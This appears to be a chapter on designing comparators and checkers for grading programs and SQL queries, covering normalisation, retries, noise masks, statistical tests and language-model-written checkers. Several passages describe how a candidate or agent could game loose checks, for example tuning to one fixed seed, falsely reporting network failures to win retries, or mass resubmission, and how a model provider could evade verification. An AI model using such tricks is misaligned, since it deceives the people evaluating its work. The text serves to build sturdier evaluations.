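| Mask file paths | The name of a temporary folder | The place where a program saved a backup |
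| Mask memory addresses | Debugging messages | An address printed in place of a customer's name |
| Mask timestamps | The time a program wrote a log entry | The deadline on an invoice |

Letter case can decide whether a database search finds anything, even though it looks like the safest of these to ignore. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), two database engineers judged 51 reference queries defective and attributed 9 of them to a case-sensitive text value, more than to any other fault on their list.

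The order of the normalisation steps also matters. If a comparator sorts log entries before masking their timestamps, the timestamps determine the order, so two logs with the same messages can fail to match. Masking the timestamps before sorting avoids this.

### Lists, multisets and sets

Sorting the outputs of database queries and removing duplicates before comparing them can hide errors. Suppose a shop paid three refunds in March: €20, €50 and €20. The reference SQL query returns the amounts from largest to smallest. Candidate A omits the sorting. Candidate B also omits it and uses the keyword DISTINCT, which removes repeated rows.

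- reference: 50, 20, 20
- candidate A: 20, 50, 20
- candidate B: 20, 50

| Results compared as | What *N* does | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | nothing | fails | fails |
| Multisets | sorts the rows | passes | fails |
| Sets | sorts the rows and removes duplicates | passes | passes |

The right comparison depends on the question. Outputs should be compared as lists if the request is for the March refunds from largest to smallest, as multisets if it is for every March refund, and as sets only if it is for which amounts occurred. Adding up candidate B's output gives a total of €70 instead of €90.

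### How text-to-SQL benchmarks compare results

Text-to-SQL systems turn a question in ordinary language into an SQL query. Benchmarks run that query and a human-written reference query on the same database and compare the results. Zhou and Lin (2026) point out in *ModularSQL* that both official scripts for BIRD, one of the main benchmarks, compare results as sets, so candidates A and B would both pass. The test suite for Spider, another widely used benchmark, compares them as multisets and would reject B.

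According to *SIRIUS-SQL* (2026), BIRD requires columns to be in the same order as in the reference, while Spider does not. BIRD therefore rejects a query that returns surnames before first names when the reference does the opposite, even though it accepts a ranking with its rows in reverse order.

Descriptions of these rules can be wrong. *Agentar-Scale-SQL* (2025), which presents a system ranked on BIRD's leaderboard, states that any difference in row order scores zero, although BIRD's official script ignores row order. *ReToolSQL* (2026) correctly says that the script compares results as unordered sets. It is safer to read the comparator's code before relying on a score.

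*BIRD-INTERACT* (2025), a benchmark in which the model can ask for clarification, normalises the queries as well as the results. Its default test deletes comments, DISTINCT and the rounding function from both the candidate and reference queries before running them. A candidate that wrongly keeps duplicates then passes, as does one that ignores a request to round. The test also runs a different query from the one the user would receive. For example, if a query returns only the first three rows of a list of cities, deleting DISTINCT can change which cities appear.

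*UniQL* (Gao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule for a version of BIRD that covers 16 database systems. It compares results as lists when a query specifies an order and as multisets when it does not. This rule rejects candidates A and B, but it can also reject a correct query that returns two tied rows in the opposite order.

### How often the comparison is wrong

Zhou and Lin rescored published answers to 1,532 BIRD questions, comparing query results as multisets instead of sets. Accuracy fell by 5.81 to 6.79 percentage points for three models running in the same system, and by 5.22 and 3.39 points for two other systems. In each case, between 8% and 10% of the queries accepted under set comparison had returned some row more or fewer times than the reference did.

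Some of these differences may be harmless, so the figures are an upper limit on the wrong acceptances caused by ignoring duplicates. In Zhou and Lin's own run, 70 queries returned at least five rows for every distinct row, which often means the query combined two tables incorrectly. When they automatically added DISTINCT to 56 such queries, 30 began to match the reference as multisets, but 8 stopped matching, so even heavy repetition is sometimes correct.

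The reference query can also be wrong. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) kept BIRD's set comparison but searched for small databases on which an accepted query and its reference gave different results. The accuracy of ten systems fell by 9.8 to 13.5 points. Because the comparison rule stayed the same, the drop measures how much BIRD's fixed test data misses. For the system with the highest official score, the search found differences for 207 accepted queries, and the researchers inspected 50 of them. The generated query was wrong in only 26% of that sample, and the reference was wrong more often. If the sample is typical, about 54 of the 207 queries were wrong, or roughly 5% of all the system's queries that BIRD had accepted.

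BIRD's rule also rejects correct queries. In *Closing the Cross-Dialect Gap*, Royer, Oester and colleagues (2026) converted each reference query into a database-neutral plan and back into SQL. Each converted query should match the original unless the conversion went wrong. On SQLite, BIRD's rule accepted 83.1% of the converted queries, while the researchers' own comparator, DF-Match, accepted 97.1%. On three other database systems, the gap was 14 to 16 percentage points.

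Royer and colleagues attribute the gap to row order and ties, but row order alone cannot make two sets differ. DF-Match also accepts reordered columns, extra columns and tiny numeric differences, which probably explains part of the gap. Royer and colleagues quote higher error rates from a 2024 study by Ascoli and colleagues (23% false positives and 29% false negatives), but do not say how much of either rate came from the comparison rule.

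DF-Match uses a language model to decide whether each question requires a particular order or number of rows, and it allows tied rows to appear in any order. Human annotators agreed with DF-Match on 99 of 103 answers where it disagreed with BIRD's rule. This is good evidence that DF-Match improves on BIRD's rule, but not that it rarely makes mistakes. The annotators were two of the paper's authors, and their instructions allowed the same harmless differences as DF-Match. The sample also excluded every answer that both comparators wrongly accepted.

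DF-Match can accept a wrong result even when it has classified the question correctly, although Royer and colleagues argue that it never does. When order does not matter, as in 86.6% of BIRD questions, it tolerates different numbers of duplicates. It would accept 20 and 50 as an answer to "List every March refund" even if one of those amounts was refunded twice.

Allowing extra columns creates a larger loophole. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Natural Language Access to Industrial Smart Meter Data* (2026) uses a relaxed score that counts a result as correct if it has the same number of rows as the reference and some selection of its columns matches. If the question is how many customers left in March, a query can return one row with the numbers from 0 to 500 in separate columns, without reading the database, and pass whenever the answer is 500 or less. DF-Match's column rule would also accept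 this result.

*SQLMorph* (2026) points out that an exact comparison penalises a harmless extra column as heavily as a real error. A compromise is to permit only extra columns that the task specifies, such as a customer number beside the customer's name. The smart-meter study also reports stricter scores beside the relaxed one. The differences between them show how many acceptances depend on ignoring column order and how many depend on allowing extra columns, so a reviewer knows which queries to inspect.

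### Two rule sets for program output

Comparators for ordinary programs have to decide how to treat errors as well as results. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, describe DiffCodeGen, a tool that asks a language model for several programs, runs them on the same inputs and picks one from the largest group that behaves alike. It compares two runs as follows:

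- If the exit codes differ, the runs differ.
- If the exit codes match, the tool unifies line endings, strips trailing whitespace, converts any value that is not text into text, and compares the results.
- If both runs succeeded, it usually ignores error output. If both failed, it compares the error output too.

Converting values to text before comparing them can hide real differences and create false ones. The number 5 and the text "5" become equal, although a program that adds 1 to the result will crash if the result is text. Python treats 1 and 1.0 as equal, but their text forms differ.

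A comparison that ignores error output after a success won't detect a missing warning, such as one saying that the program skipped 40 damaged records. Including error output after a failure can cause the comparison to treat two programs as different when both correctly reject the same invalid date but word the error differently. These mistakes matter less in DiffCodeGen, which only chooses among candidates, than they would in a comparator that decides whether to accept a program.

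*OBsmith* (Jiang, Zhu and Khurshid, 2026) tests JavaScript obfuscators, which rewrite programs to make them hard to read without changing what they do. The rewritten program must print the same output as the original, and any error must have the same type and message. The comparator ignores stack traces, which list the function calls that led to an error, because their file names and line numbers vary.

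Comparing errors revealed a bug in the obfuscator JS-Confuser. It sometimes replaced the error for an unknown variable with the value "undefined", so programs that should have stopped kept running. This was one of the 11 bugs that Jiang and colleagues found in two obfuscators.

Ignoring stack traces could hide an error that comes from the wrong place. For example, a program might report "file not found" when opening its settings, while the reference reports the same error when opening the customer's data. OBsmith largely makes up for this by adding log statements to each program before obfuscation. These record which blocks of code run and what values the variables hold, and the logs must match too. A correct rewrite by an agent would usually fail this test because its blocks and variables differ from the reference's. A comparator for rewrites therefore needs another way to tell the two errors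 apart, such as requiring each message to name the missing file.

OBsmith also counts two runs as matching if both exceed 60 seconds. A reference that needs 61 seconds would match a candidate that never finishes. A safer comparator would give no verdict on that input, or rerun both programs with a longer limit.

### Masking by pattern

Many comparators use regular expressions to replace parts of an output with a placeholder. A pattern might replace every date with the word DATE, usually because some dates change from run to run. On an invoice, this masks the payment deadline as well as the printing date, so a program that sets every deadline to 1 January 1970 passes the comparison.

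Patterns can also match too much text. Suppose a pattern meant to remove file locations deletes everything from the word "at" to the end of the line. It shortens "Payment failed at step 3: card expired" to "Payment failed", so the comparator cannot distinguish an expired card from a lost connection.

Checking a masked field preserves more information than deleting it. The comparator can require that the printing date is a real date and falls between the start and end of the run. It can also check that a file path lies inside the permitted folder and that the file exists.

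The exact values of memory addresses do not matter, but whether two addresses are equal may. The comparator can replace the first address in each output with ADDR1, the next new one with ADDR2, and so on, reusing the same label whenever an address recurs. If the reference prints one object twice and the candidate prints two separate objects, the labels will differ. Using a single placeholder for all addresses would hide this difference.

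### Building a normaliser

The opposite mistake is to normalise nothing. If a task asks for data in JSON, a common text format for structured data, a byte-for-byte comparison rejects a correct program for putting a space after each colon or listing "price" before "name", even though neither choice changes the data.

A byte-for-byte comparison is still a good starting point. The designer can run it on a few correct programs, examine each difference, and add a rule only if the specification allows that detail to vary. If the specification doesn't cover the detail, the designer should add it there before changing the comparator. When Gao and colleagues translated BIRD's reference queries for other database systems, they knew their strict comparison would reject some reasonable translations, so they sent the cases it could not settle to two human reviewers. Manual review works when there are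 few rejections, but it is too slow for an agent that submits thousands of programs.

For structured data, the comparator should use a parser, which splits the text into its parts, instead of deleting characters by pattern. A JSON parser lets it ignore the order of named fields while preserving the order of lists, and a SQL parser lets it ignore the case of keywords without changing the text inside quotation marks. The rules in *OptiSQL* (2026) for comparing the text of SQL queries are suitably cautious. They standardise keyword case, whitespace and punctuation spacing, and reorder conditions joined by AND at the same level. Parsing can lose information too. If a JSON object contains the same field twice, many parsers keep only the last value, so the comparator should check for repeated fields first.

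The designer can then test the normaliser by damaging a correct output in specific ways and seeing which changes it hides. This takes little time because no program has to run again. Suppose an export lists each order on three lines, for the customer code, the price and the delivery date. The specification allows the orders in any sequence. A careless normaliser ignores letter case, masks every date and sorts all the lines:

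| Damage to a correct output | Correct verdict | Actual verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two whole orders | accept | accept |
| Delete an order | reject | reject |
| Change one digit of a price | reject | reject |
| Change customer code aB7 to AB7 | reject | accept |
| Move a delivery date to 1970 | reject | accept |
| Swap the prices of two orders | reject | accept |

The comparator misses the last fault because sorting separates each price from its customer. If it instead parses each order as one record and sorts the records, it still accepts the orders in any sequence but rejects the swapped prices. It catches the other two faults if it keeps the letter case of customer codes and compares delivery dates exactly.

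## Allowing for outputs that vary between runs

Some programs give different outputs for the same input on different runs, so a difference between the candidate and the reference may not indicate an error. Comparators usually handle this by retrying failed tests, ignoring the parts of the output that vary, or comparing averages, but each of these gives a wrong program another way to pass. The designer should therefore try to remove the variation before allowing for it.

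### Removing variation at its source

Dutta, Shi and colleagues (2020) list waits for slow operations, concurrency, test order and randomness among the most common causes of flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on unchanged code. Most sources of variation have a standard remedy:

| Source | How to remove it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | Fix the seed, the number from which a program generates its random values | A correct candidate may use the values in a different order |
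| Thread timing | Combine the threads' results in a fixed order | Some operations become much slower |
| Order of additions | Always split a sum in the same way | Another program may split it differently |
| Clock | Give both programs the same artificial time | A program that waits for time to pass may hang |
| External services | Record the replies once and replay them | The candidate may send a request that has no recorded reply |
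| Earlier tests | Start each run with clean files and a clean database | Each test takes longer |

Fixing the seed works best when comparing two versions of the same program. Suppose a reference simulates ten customers by drawing an arrival time and then a purchase for each. A correct candidate that draws all the arrival times first will simulate different customers from the same seed. Passing the random values to both programs as input solves this, if the task allows it.

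Dutta, Shi and Misailovic (2021) point out in *FLEX* that a single fixed seed can also hide faults, because the test uses the same random values every time. An agent could even adjust its program until it passed for that seed alone. Choosing several new seeds after the agent submits its program prevents this.

### What reproducible model inference costs

Removing variation between runs can take a lot of work, as language models show. A model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using a score for each possible next token. At a temperature setting of zero, it always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should always give the same text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes sending one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000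 responses began with the same 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

Generated text can vary between runs because the batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together, varies. Kernels split their sums differently for small and large batches, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. In one test, entries in the first row of a matrix product changed by as much as 1,669 depending on whether the GPU processed that row alone or with 2,047 others. The terms in each sum were huge and mostly cancelled, so this difference was less than a millionth of the sum of the terms' absolute values. Thread timing is the usual explanation for the variation, but the calculations that generate text seldom depend on which thread finishes first. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times, the results were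 identical.

The lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add each request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard kernels, 55 with the first reproducible version and 42 after an improvement to attention. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, a program for serving models, compared with about 62% for the lab's version.

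The slowdown can be much larger. *CoRun* (2026) found that batch-invariant matrix multiplications took up to 36 times as long as standard ones. In an experiment in *LLM-42* (2026), requiring reproducible output for one of the 11 requests in a batch cut the batch's throughput by 56%, because all 11 had to use the slower kernels.

Newer systems keep most of the fast kernels. *CoRun* pads batches to a common shape, and *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch size for runs that must match. *LLM-42* generates text the fast way, checks it against a reproducible calculation and redoes any part that differs.

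Reproducible modes do not always cover everything that a server varies. *Vosti* (2026) tested the reproducible modes of SGLang and vLLM while changing settings such as how the server divided long prompts and reused earlier work, and both produced scores that did not match exactly. Changing the number of GPUs that share a calculation can also alter the output, according to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*. A tester who relies on exact agreement should therefore keep the whole configuration fixed.

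### What reproducibility makes possible

Small numeric differences can cause large differences in a model's measured ability. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that one reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9% at temperature zero, and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens, depending on the type and number of GPUs and the batch size. If a team replaces a kernel and accepts any change in accuracy within that range, it could miss a real loss of accuracy caused by the new kernel.

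Reproducibility also helps with reinforcement learning, where one program generates a model's answers and another uses them to train it. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, training collapsed partway through when the two programs calculated slightly different probabilities and nothing corrected for the mismatch. Training ran smoothly when the probabilities matched exactly. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes an open-source training run in which the probabilities also matched exactly.

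Reproducibility helps a differential comparison because a reproducible candidate always gets the same verdict on the same input. Any variation between its runs is then evidence of a fault, as with the uninitialised memory in Wafer's softmax kernel. But a reproducible candidate may add numbers in a different order from the reference, so the comparator still needs a numeric tolerance.

### Retries

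If some variation remains, the simplest allowance is to run a failed test again. The table shows how often three programs pass under different rules, assuming that the runs are independent:

| Program | Passes any of 5 runs | Passes at least 3 of 5 | Passes all 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong program, right 30% of the time | 83% | 16% | 0.24% |
| Wrong program, right 90% of the time | over 99.99% | 99% | 59% |
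| Correct program that fails 1% of runs for outside reasons | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 95% |

Accepting a program if any run succeeds makes the first program look almost reliable. Requiring all five runs to succeed nearly always rejects it and rejects the correct program only 5% of the time, but a program that is wrong one time in ten still passes more than half the time. Rejecting that program 95% of the time would take 29 runs, and the correct program would pass all 29 only 75% of the time.

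Teams use retries because small failure rates add up. If each of 100 tests fails 1% of the time for reasons unrelated to the program, a correct program passes them all only 37% of the time. With one retry per test, it passes them all 99% of the time.

*FLEX*, a tool that repairs flaky tests, sometimes recommends retries and calculates how many runs to permit. If a test fails with probability *p* and the developer wants it to pass with probability *C*, the number of runs is

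n = log(1 − C) / log p, rounded up

For a test that fails 70% of the time, 13 runs are enough for a 99% chance of at least one success. The formula is reasonable if the program is correct, as *FLEX* assumes. It can't be used to check whether a new candidate is correct, because almost any program that sometimes succeeds will pass given enough attempts.

A better policy is to retry only when something outside the candidate failed, such as the network, and to treat a wrong value as an immediate failure. The harness should identify the cause from its own records rather than the candidate's error messages, because a candidate that can't produce an answer could report a network failure to get another attempt.

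Resubmission has the same effect as retrying. The program that is right 30% of the time passes all five runs only once in about 400 attempts, but an agent that submits it 300 times has a 52% chance of at least one acceptance. Keeping the first verdict for each version of a program prevents this, but an agent could still get new verdicts by making trivial edits unless the harness also limits the number of submissions.

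### Noise masks

A comparator can also ignore the parts of an output that vary. Twitter's *Diffy* (2015) describes a tool that finds these parts by running the old code twice. Diffy tests web services, which answer requests over a network, and sends each request to three programs:

- the candidate, which runs the new code
- the primary, which runs the last version known to be good
- the secondary, which runs the same version as the primary

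The new code cannot cause a difference between the primary and the secondary. Such differences come from timestamps, random numbers or live data that changes between requests.

One request is not enough to identify a noisy field, because the two old copies may agree by chance. In Twitter's example of a random true-or-false value, the primary and secondary agree and the candidate differs on a quarter of requests, which looks like a fault. Diffy therefore counts, over all requests, how often the primary disagrees with the secondary and how often it disagrees with the candidate. If the two rates are roughly equal, Diffy ignores the differences.

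Equal rates of disagreement do not show that the programs behave alike. Suppose a service randomly shows each visitor one of two pages, A or B, with equal probability. The primary and secondary disagree half the time. A candidate that always shows page A also disagrees with the primary half the time, so Diffy ignores the fault even though the candidate never shows page B. The rate would be one half whatever the candidate's probability of showing page A.

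Fields that differ on every request get even less scrutiny. The two old copies never give the same order number, so a candidate could give every customer order number 7 and still show the expected 100% disagreement rate.

Noise can also hide an occasional error. If live data makes the old copies disagree about a price on 20% of requests, and the candidate gets an additional 1% of prices wrong, its disagreement rate rises only to 20.8%. Over 1,000 requests, chance typically moves the gap between the two rates by nearly two percentage points. Over 100,000 requests, chance moves it by about 0.2 points, which makes the error measurable, but the comparison will detect it only if "roughly equal" means a gap well below one point.

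These weaknesses matter beyond Twitter, since Microsoft's *Shadow Testing* calls Diffy one of the most popular tools of its kind and lists Airbnb among its users. The remedy is to replace each mask with a check on whatever should stay true. The checks here are that every order number should be new and refer to a stored order, and that each page should appear about half the time over many visits.

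### Comparing distributions

For a program whose output is meant to be random, the comparator can run both programs many times and compare the results as a whole. It then has to choose which features of the results to compare. Suppose a reference simulates a bakery's daily demand, with every whole number from 0 to 200 equally likely. The mean is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 58. Three wrong candidates pass increasingly demanding checks:

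| Candidate's output | Mean | Mean and spread | Share of days at each number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100 | passes | fails | fails |
| 42 or 158, equally often | passes | passes | fails |
| 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 200, then again from 0 | passes | passes | passes |

The last candidate produces every number equally often, but anyone who knows today's demand can predict tomorrow's. Catching it requires comparing consecutive days.

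Many statistical tests also accept the candidate unless its results differ significantly from the reference's, so weak evidence wrongly counts in the candidate's favour. Suppose the reference averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and a wrong candidate averages 90 with the same standard deviation. With five runs of each, the candidate usually passes because chance often produces a difference of 10. With 100 runs of each, it usually fails. But if the candidate's standard deviation rises to 100, it usually passes even with 100 runs, because the noise hides the error.

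An equivalence test avoids this. The designer chooses the largest acceptable difference, say 5, and accepts the candidate only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −5 and 5. Extra noise or too few runs then lead to rejection. The drawback is that a correct candidate in this example needs about 1,000 runs of each program to pass almost every time.

### Setting bounds for random tests

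Developers of machine-learning software often test a randomized algorithm by measuring the quality of its result and requiring the measurement to stay within a bound. *FLEX* sets the bound from the program's variation between runs. It runs the test at least 100 times, fits a curve to the most extreme measurements, and uses the curve to estimate a value that a correct run would rarely exceed.

One test in pyPESTO, a library for estimating the parameters of mathematical models, checks whether random samples follow the right distribution. It measures the largest gap between the expected and actual shares of samples below any given value, and originally required this gap to be less than 0.1. The test failed in 17 of 500 runs on unchanged code. *FLEX* estimated that a bound of 0.2 would let 99.9% of runs pass, and a million further runs confirmed the estimate.

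Dutta and colleagues applied *FLEX* to 35 flaky tests. *FLEX* proposed a bound from the fitted curve for 17 of them, a bound from resampled measurements for 2, and retries for 9. The other 7 already had bounds looser than *FLEX* would have chosen. Because the tool assumes that the code is correct, it will also widen a bound to allow errors caused by a real fault.

A later tool weighs flakiness against the faults that a test catches. Xia, Dutta and colleagues, in *FASER*, ran each test on the original program and on mutants, then looked for a bound that caught more mutants while letting the original pass at least 99% of the time. One test they studied belongs to cleverhans, a library of methods for fooling machine-learning models. It measures the share of a model's answers that an attack fails to change, so lower is better:

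| Bound | Mutants caught | Estimated chance that the correct program passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (original) | 77% | over 99% |
| 0.29 (chosen by *FASER*) | 88% | 99% |
| 0.18 | 95% | 84% |

The correct program never exceeded 0.24 in 100 runs, so the original bound left a wide margin in which faults could go undetected. Of the 87 tests that Xia and colleagues examined, 23 had bounds loose enough for *FASER* to improve noticeably. On average, these tests caught 36% of mutants before *FASER* tightened their bounds and 52% afterward. One had caught none of its 51 mutants before the change.

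These percentages probably overstate how many faults the tests catch, because Xia and colleagues counted only mutants that visibly changed the measured quantity. A fault that leaves the quantity unchanged can pass at any bound. *Automated Assertion Generation and Regression Testing for Machine Learning Notebooks* (2025) extends the approach by generating checks for individual steps of a program, which can reveal faults that don't show up in a final score.

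Neither tool shows how common loose bounds are overall, since *FLEX* examined tests that sometimes failed and *FASER* examined tests that never did. But numeric tolerances seem to loosen over time. Shi searched the histories of 11 GPU kernel libraries and estimated that developers had loosened test tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they had tightened them. This is unsurprising, because tests interrupt people's work when they fail too often but not when they pass too often.

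### Hiding inside the permitted variation

Companies that run language models have a financial reason to exploit allowances for varying output. A provider can save money by quantising a model to fewer bits and presenting the output as coming from the full model. The customer cannot detect this just by rerunning the prompt and comparing the text, because an honest provider with different hardware may also produce different text.

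Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) show in *DiFR* how a check on average cross-entropy fails. Cross-entropy measures how unlikely the provider's tokens are according to a trusted copy of the model. The researchers quantised a model to 4 bits and adjusted its temperature until its average cross-entropy matched that of the full model. The check then did little better than guessing.

Their own method removes most of the randomness by having the provider and the verifier share a seed. Many systems choose a token by adding a random number to each token's score and picking the highest total. With the same seed, the random numbers are identical, so only small numeric differences remain, and an honest provider's tokens match the verifier's more than 98% of the time. When the tokens differ, the verifier measures how far the provider's token falls below the verifier's top choice. Rounding could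 explain a gap of 0.02, but almost certainly not a gap of 3. Averaged over 300 tokens, these gaps distinguished the 4-bit model from the full one almost perfectly.

The method works less well when the verifier has to allow for honest providers using many kinds of hardware. For one model, Karvonen and colleagues combined results from two types of GPU to define normal variation. The method could then no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0, although it could when the provider and verifier used identical equipment. Running the same model with a different program changed the outputs about as much as one form of quantisation did, so they left that program out of the main allowance for normal variation. Including it would have let a cheating provider use that quantisation unnoticed.

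An attacker who tampers with model files can exploit the same weakness. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) found that harmless differences between quantised copies of a model varied tenfold in size depending on the software that produced them. A verifier who does not know which software a supplier used has to allow for the largest of these differences, so the attacker can change more of the model undetected.

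A provider can also behave honestly when a check is likely and cheat otherwise. Requests at temperature zero are convenient for spot checks because the verifier needs no shared seed, but a provider could serve the full model for those requests and a cheaper one for all others. Another kind of check compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations. It can detect 4-bit quantisation from two tokens, but it does not show that the model chose the text, because a provider could write any text, run the real model on it and submit valid records.

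### Which variation to allow

A reasonable default is to allow the candidate only the variation that the reference shows or the specification permits. The tester runs the reference repeatedly on each input, notes what changes, and checks the specification for any other permitted variation. This rejects a candidate with a new timing fault, but it can also reject a correct candidate or accept a faulty one.

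A small number of reference runs will miss rare but legitimate outputs. In the Feynman experiment, "New York City" appeared in 0.8% of answers. Ten runs would miss it 92% of the time, and 100 runs 45% of the time. A tester would need 373 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the reference runs miss an output and the specification doesn't mention it, the comparator will reject a correct candidate that produces it.

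The reference program's output may vary because of a fault. If a timing error makes the old program lose one order in a thousand, the rule would let the new program lose orders too. The tester needs to know why an output varies before allowing the variation.

A program can produce the wrong pattern of outputs across runs even if each output is acceptable. A raffle program that always picks the first entrant returns a winner that the reference could also have picked, so the tester has to compare many draws to reject it fairly. The tester also has to check related fields together. If the reference returns a random city with its postcode, checking each field separately would let through a Paris address with a Berlin postcode.

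Finally, the specification may permit something that users cannot safely accept. *Chai* (Villa, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a case involving JSON Web Tokens, signed messages that many websites use to confirm who a user is. The standard lets a token carry the key for checking its own signature. In 2018 the library node-jose trusted such keys by default, so an attacker could forge a token, sign it and include the matching key. The signature was valid and the standard allowed the key, but applications had assumed that a valid signature meant a trusted sender.

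Villa and colleagues compared 47 security libraries, traced disagreements like this one to the applications that used those libraries, and found more than 100 suspected vulnerabilities there. A comparator that ignored every difference the standard permits would have discarded these leads. When a candidate replaces a library that is stricter than its specification, the comparator should therefore require the same strictness unless someone has checked that no application depends on it.

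## Judging tasks that have several correct outputs

Some tasks have several correct answers even if nothing varies between runs. A route planner may find two equally short routes, and a scheduling program may put independent jobs in either order. Two correct programs can then give answers that differ on every run in substance, not just in rounding or layout.

Normalisation helps only if all the correct answers can be converted to the same form. For example, if a query may return its rows in any order, the comparator can sort them. Two different routes can't be converted to the same form unless the normaliser deletes the route. Storing every correct answer is seldom practical either. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *CodeContests+*, a revised collection of programming-contest problems, that *n* items can have up to *n*! valid orders, which is about 3.6 million for ten items.

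A checker tests whether an output satisfies the task, without requiring it to equal the reference output. It usually reads the input, the candidate output and the reference output. Programming contests use many checkers and call them special judges.

### A checker for shortest routes

Suppose the task is to find a shortest route from town A to town E, and to print its length and the towns along it. The map offers four ways to get there:

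- through B: 2 km, then 3 km
- through C: 4 km, then 1 km
- through D: 3 km, then 4 km
- by a direct road: 9 km

The reference prints a route's length in km and its towns as "5: A, B, E". A candidate that prints "5: A, C, E" is also correct, but an exact comparison rejects it. A comparator that looks only at the towns and allows one to differ accepts the route through C, but it also accepts the route through D, which is 2 km too long. Both routes differ from the reference's by one town, so no similarity threshold can separate them. A comparator that checks only the length accepts a program that prints 5 and no route.

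A checker can instead require three things:

1. The route starts at A, ends at E and follows roads on the map.
2. The stated length is the sum of the roads on the route.
3. The stated length equals the reference's.

Leaving out any one of these lets a wrong answer through:

| Missing condition | Wrong answer that passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | "5: C, E, C, E, C, E", which drives the 1 km road five times and never visits A |
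| 2 | "5: A, D, E", a 7 km route with a false length |
| 3 | "9: A, E", the direct road |

Leaving out the third condition weakens the check the most, because a program can then pass without searching for a short route. A program that exploits either of the other gaps must still work out that the shortest length is 5.

The checker should also confirm that an output is valid before comparing its score with the reference's. If a valid route is shorter than the reference's, the reference is wrong, and the checker should report a broken test. Wang and colleagues print a checker, written by a language model, that can return such a verdict. The task being judged is to connect several squares of a garden with concrete while destroying as few flowers as possible. The code compares the number of flowers destroyed with the reference's before it checks that the concrete connects the squares, so it would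 report a faulty reference when given a plan with no concrete, correctly labelled as destroying no flowers.

A checker can judge some tasks without relying on the reference. For example, the route planner could also print every town's distance from A, which is 0, 2, 4, 3 and 5 km for towns A to E. The checker then tests that A's distance is 0 and that no road is shorter than the difference between the distances at its two ends. If both conditions hold, no route to E can be shorter than 5 km, so a valid route of that length is a shortest route.

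Other outputs are hard to check. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) give the example of deciding whether two networks have the same structure. Their system, *CodeHacker*, searches for inputs on which contest programs fail. Human experts had to write or repair checkers or input validators in fewer than 5% of their cases, mostly for difficult problems.

### How often exact comparison fails

Wang and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the problems on Codeforces, a large contest site, have several correct answers. In *ScaleBox*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 34,757 Python problems from a training collection, and it labeled 14.57% as needing a checker. About a fifth of these needed only a numeric tolerance, so roughly 11% of the problems classified had correct answers that differed in substance.

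For 59% of the problems that needed a checker (nearly 9% of the collection), the collection's own correct solution failed an exact comparison with the stored outputs. A model trained with this comparison would get no reward for producing those correct solutions.

The tests in the original CodeContests collection are worse. Wang and colleagues ran them on 1.72 million past submissions already labelled correct or incorrect. On more than 4,000 of 10,166 problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions. They also rejected at least 90% of the incorrect ones, so they would have seemed excellent to anyone who measured only false acceptances. The causes were missing checkers and invalid test inputs. Wang and colleagues did not separate their effects, but a third of the collection's generated inputs broke the rules of their problems, so invalid inputs may explain much of the result.

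*Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) describes a benchmark that avoids the difficulty by excluding every problem that needs a special judge. This keeps its scoring consistent, but its results may not carry over to problems with several correct outputs.

### Checkers written by language models

Each of these problems needs its own checker, so dataset builders have language models write the checkers. In Wang and colleagues' system, an agent reads the problem and picks a ready-made comparator if only one answer is correct, or writes a checker if several are. The system then runs the checker on the sample output from the problem statement and asks for a revision if the checker rejects that output. This catches some checkers that are too strict, but a checker that accepts everything would pass.

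Zheng and colleagues also require each checker to reject empty or known wrong outputs. They measured the accuracy of the checkers that survived on 27 hard problems, using 269 correct and 260 incorrect submissions and human-written checkers as the standard:

| Model that wrote the checkers | Correct submissions accepted | Incorrect submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.3% | 13.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96.3% | 11.5% |
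| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90.0% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 90.3% | 15.8% |

These checkers recognise correct answers much better than exact comparison does, but they accept too many wrong ones to use on hard tasks. If one submission in ten is correct, even the Claude checkers would accept slightly more incorrect programs than correct ones. The sample is small, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes.

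A model may also fail to produce a usable checker. In *Klear-CodeTest*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a model write checkers for 700 problems that needed them, and counted a checker as valid if it passed more than 95% of 100 test cases. The first drafts were valid for 334 problems. After a model reviewed and corrected the drafts, the number rose to 426, or 61%. Most corrections made the validity checks stricter or the numeric tolerances more reasonable.

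Shi and colleagues test each checker for both kinds of error. A language model writes a wrong output that looks right, such as one that meets only some of the conditions, and a valid output that differs from the reference's. If the checker misjudges either output, the model repairs the checker. The model could be mistaken about which outputs are valid, so it uses very small inputs and writes out its reasoning for a separate model to audit. *AutoCode* (2025) describes a simpler method, in which a model writes 40 test cases with the expected verdicts and the system keeps the best of three checkers. However, the verdicts and the checkers come from the same model, so they may contain the same mistakes.

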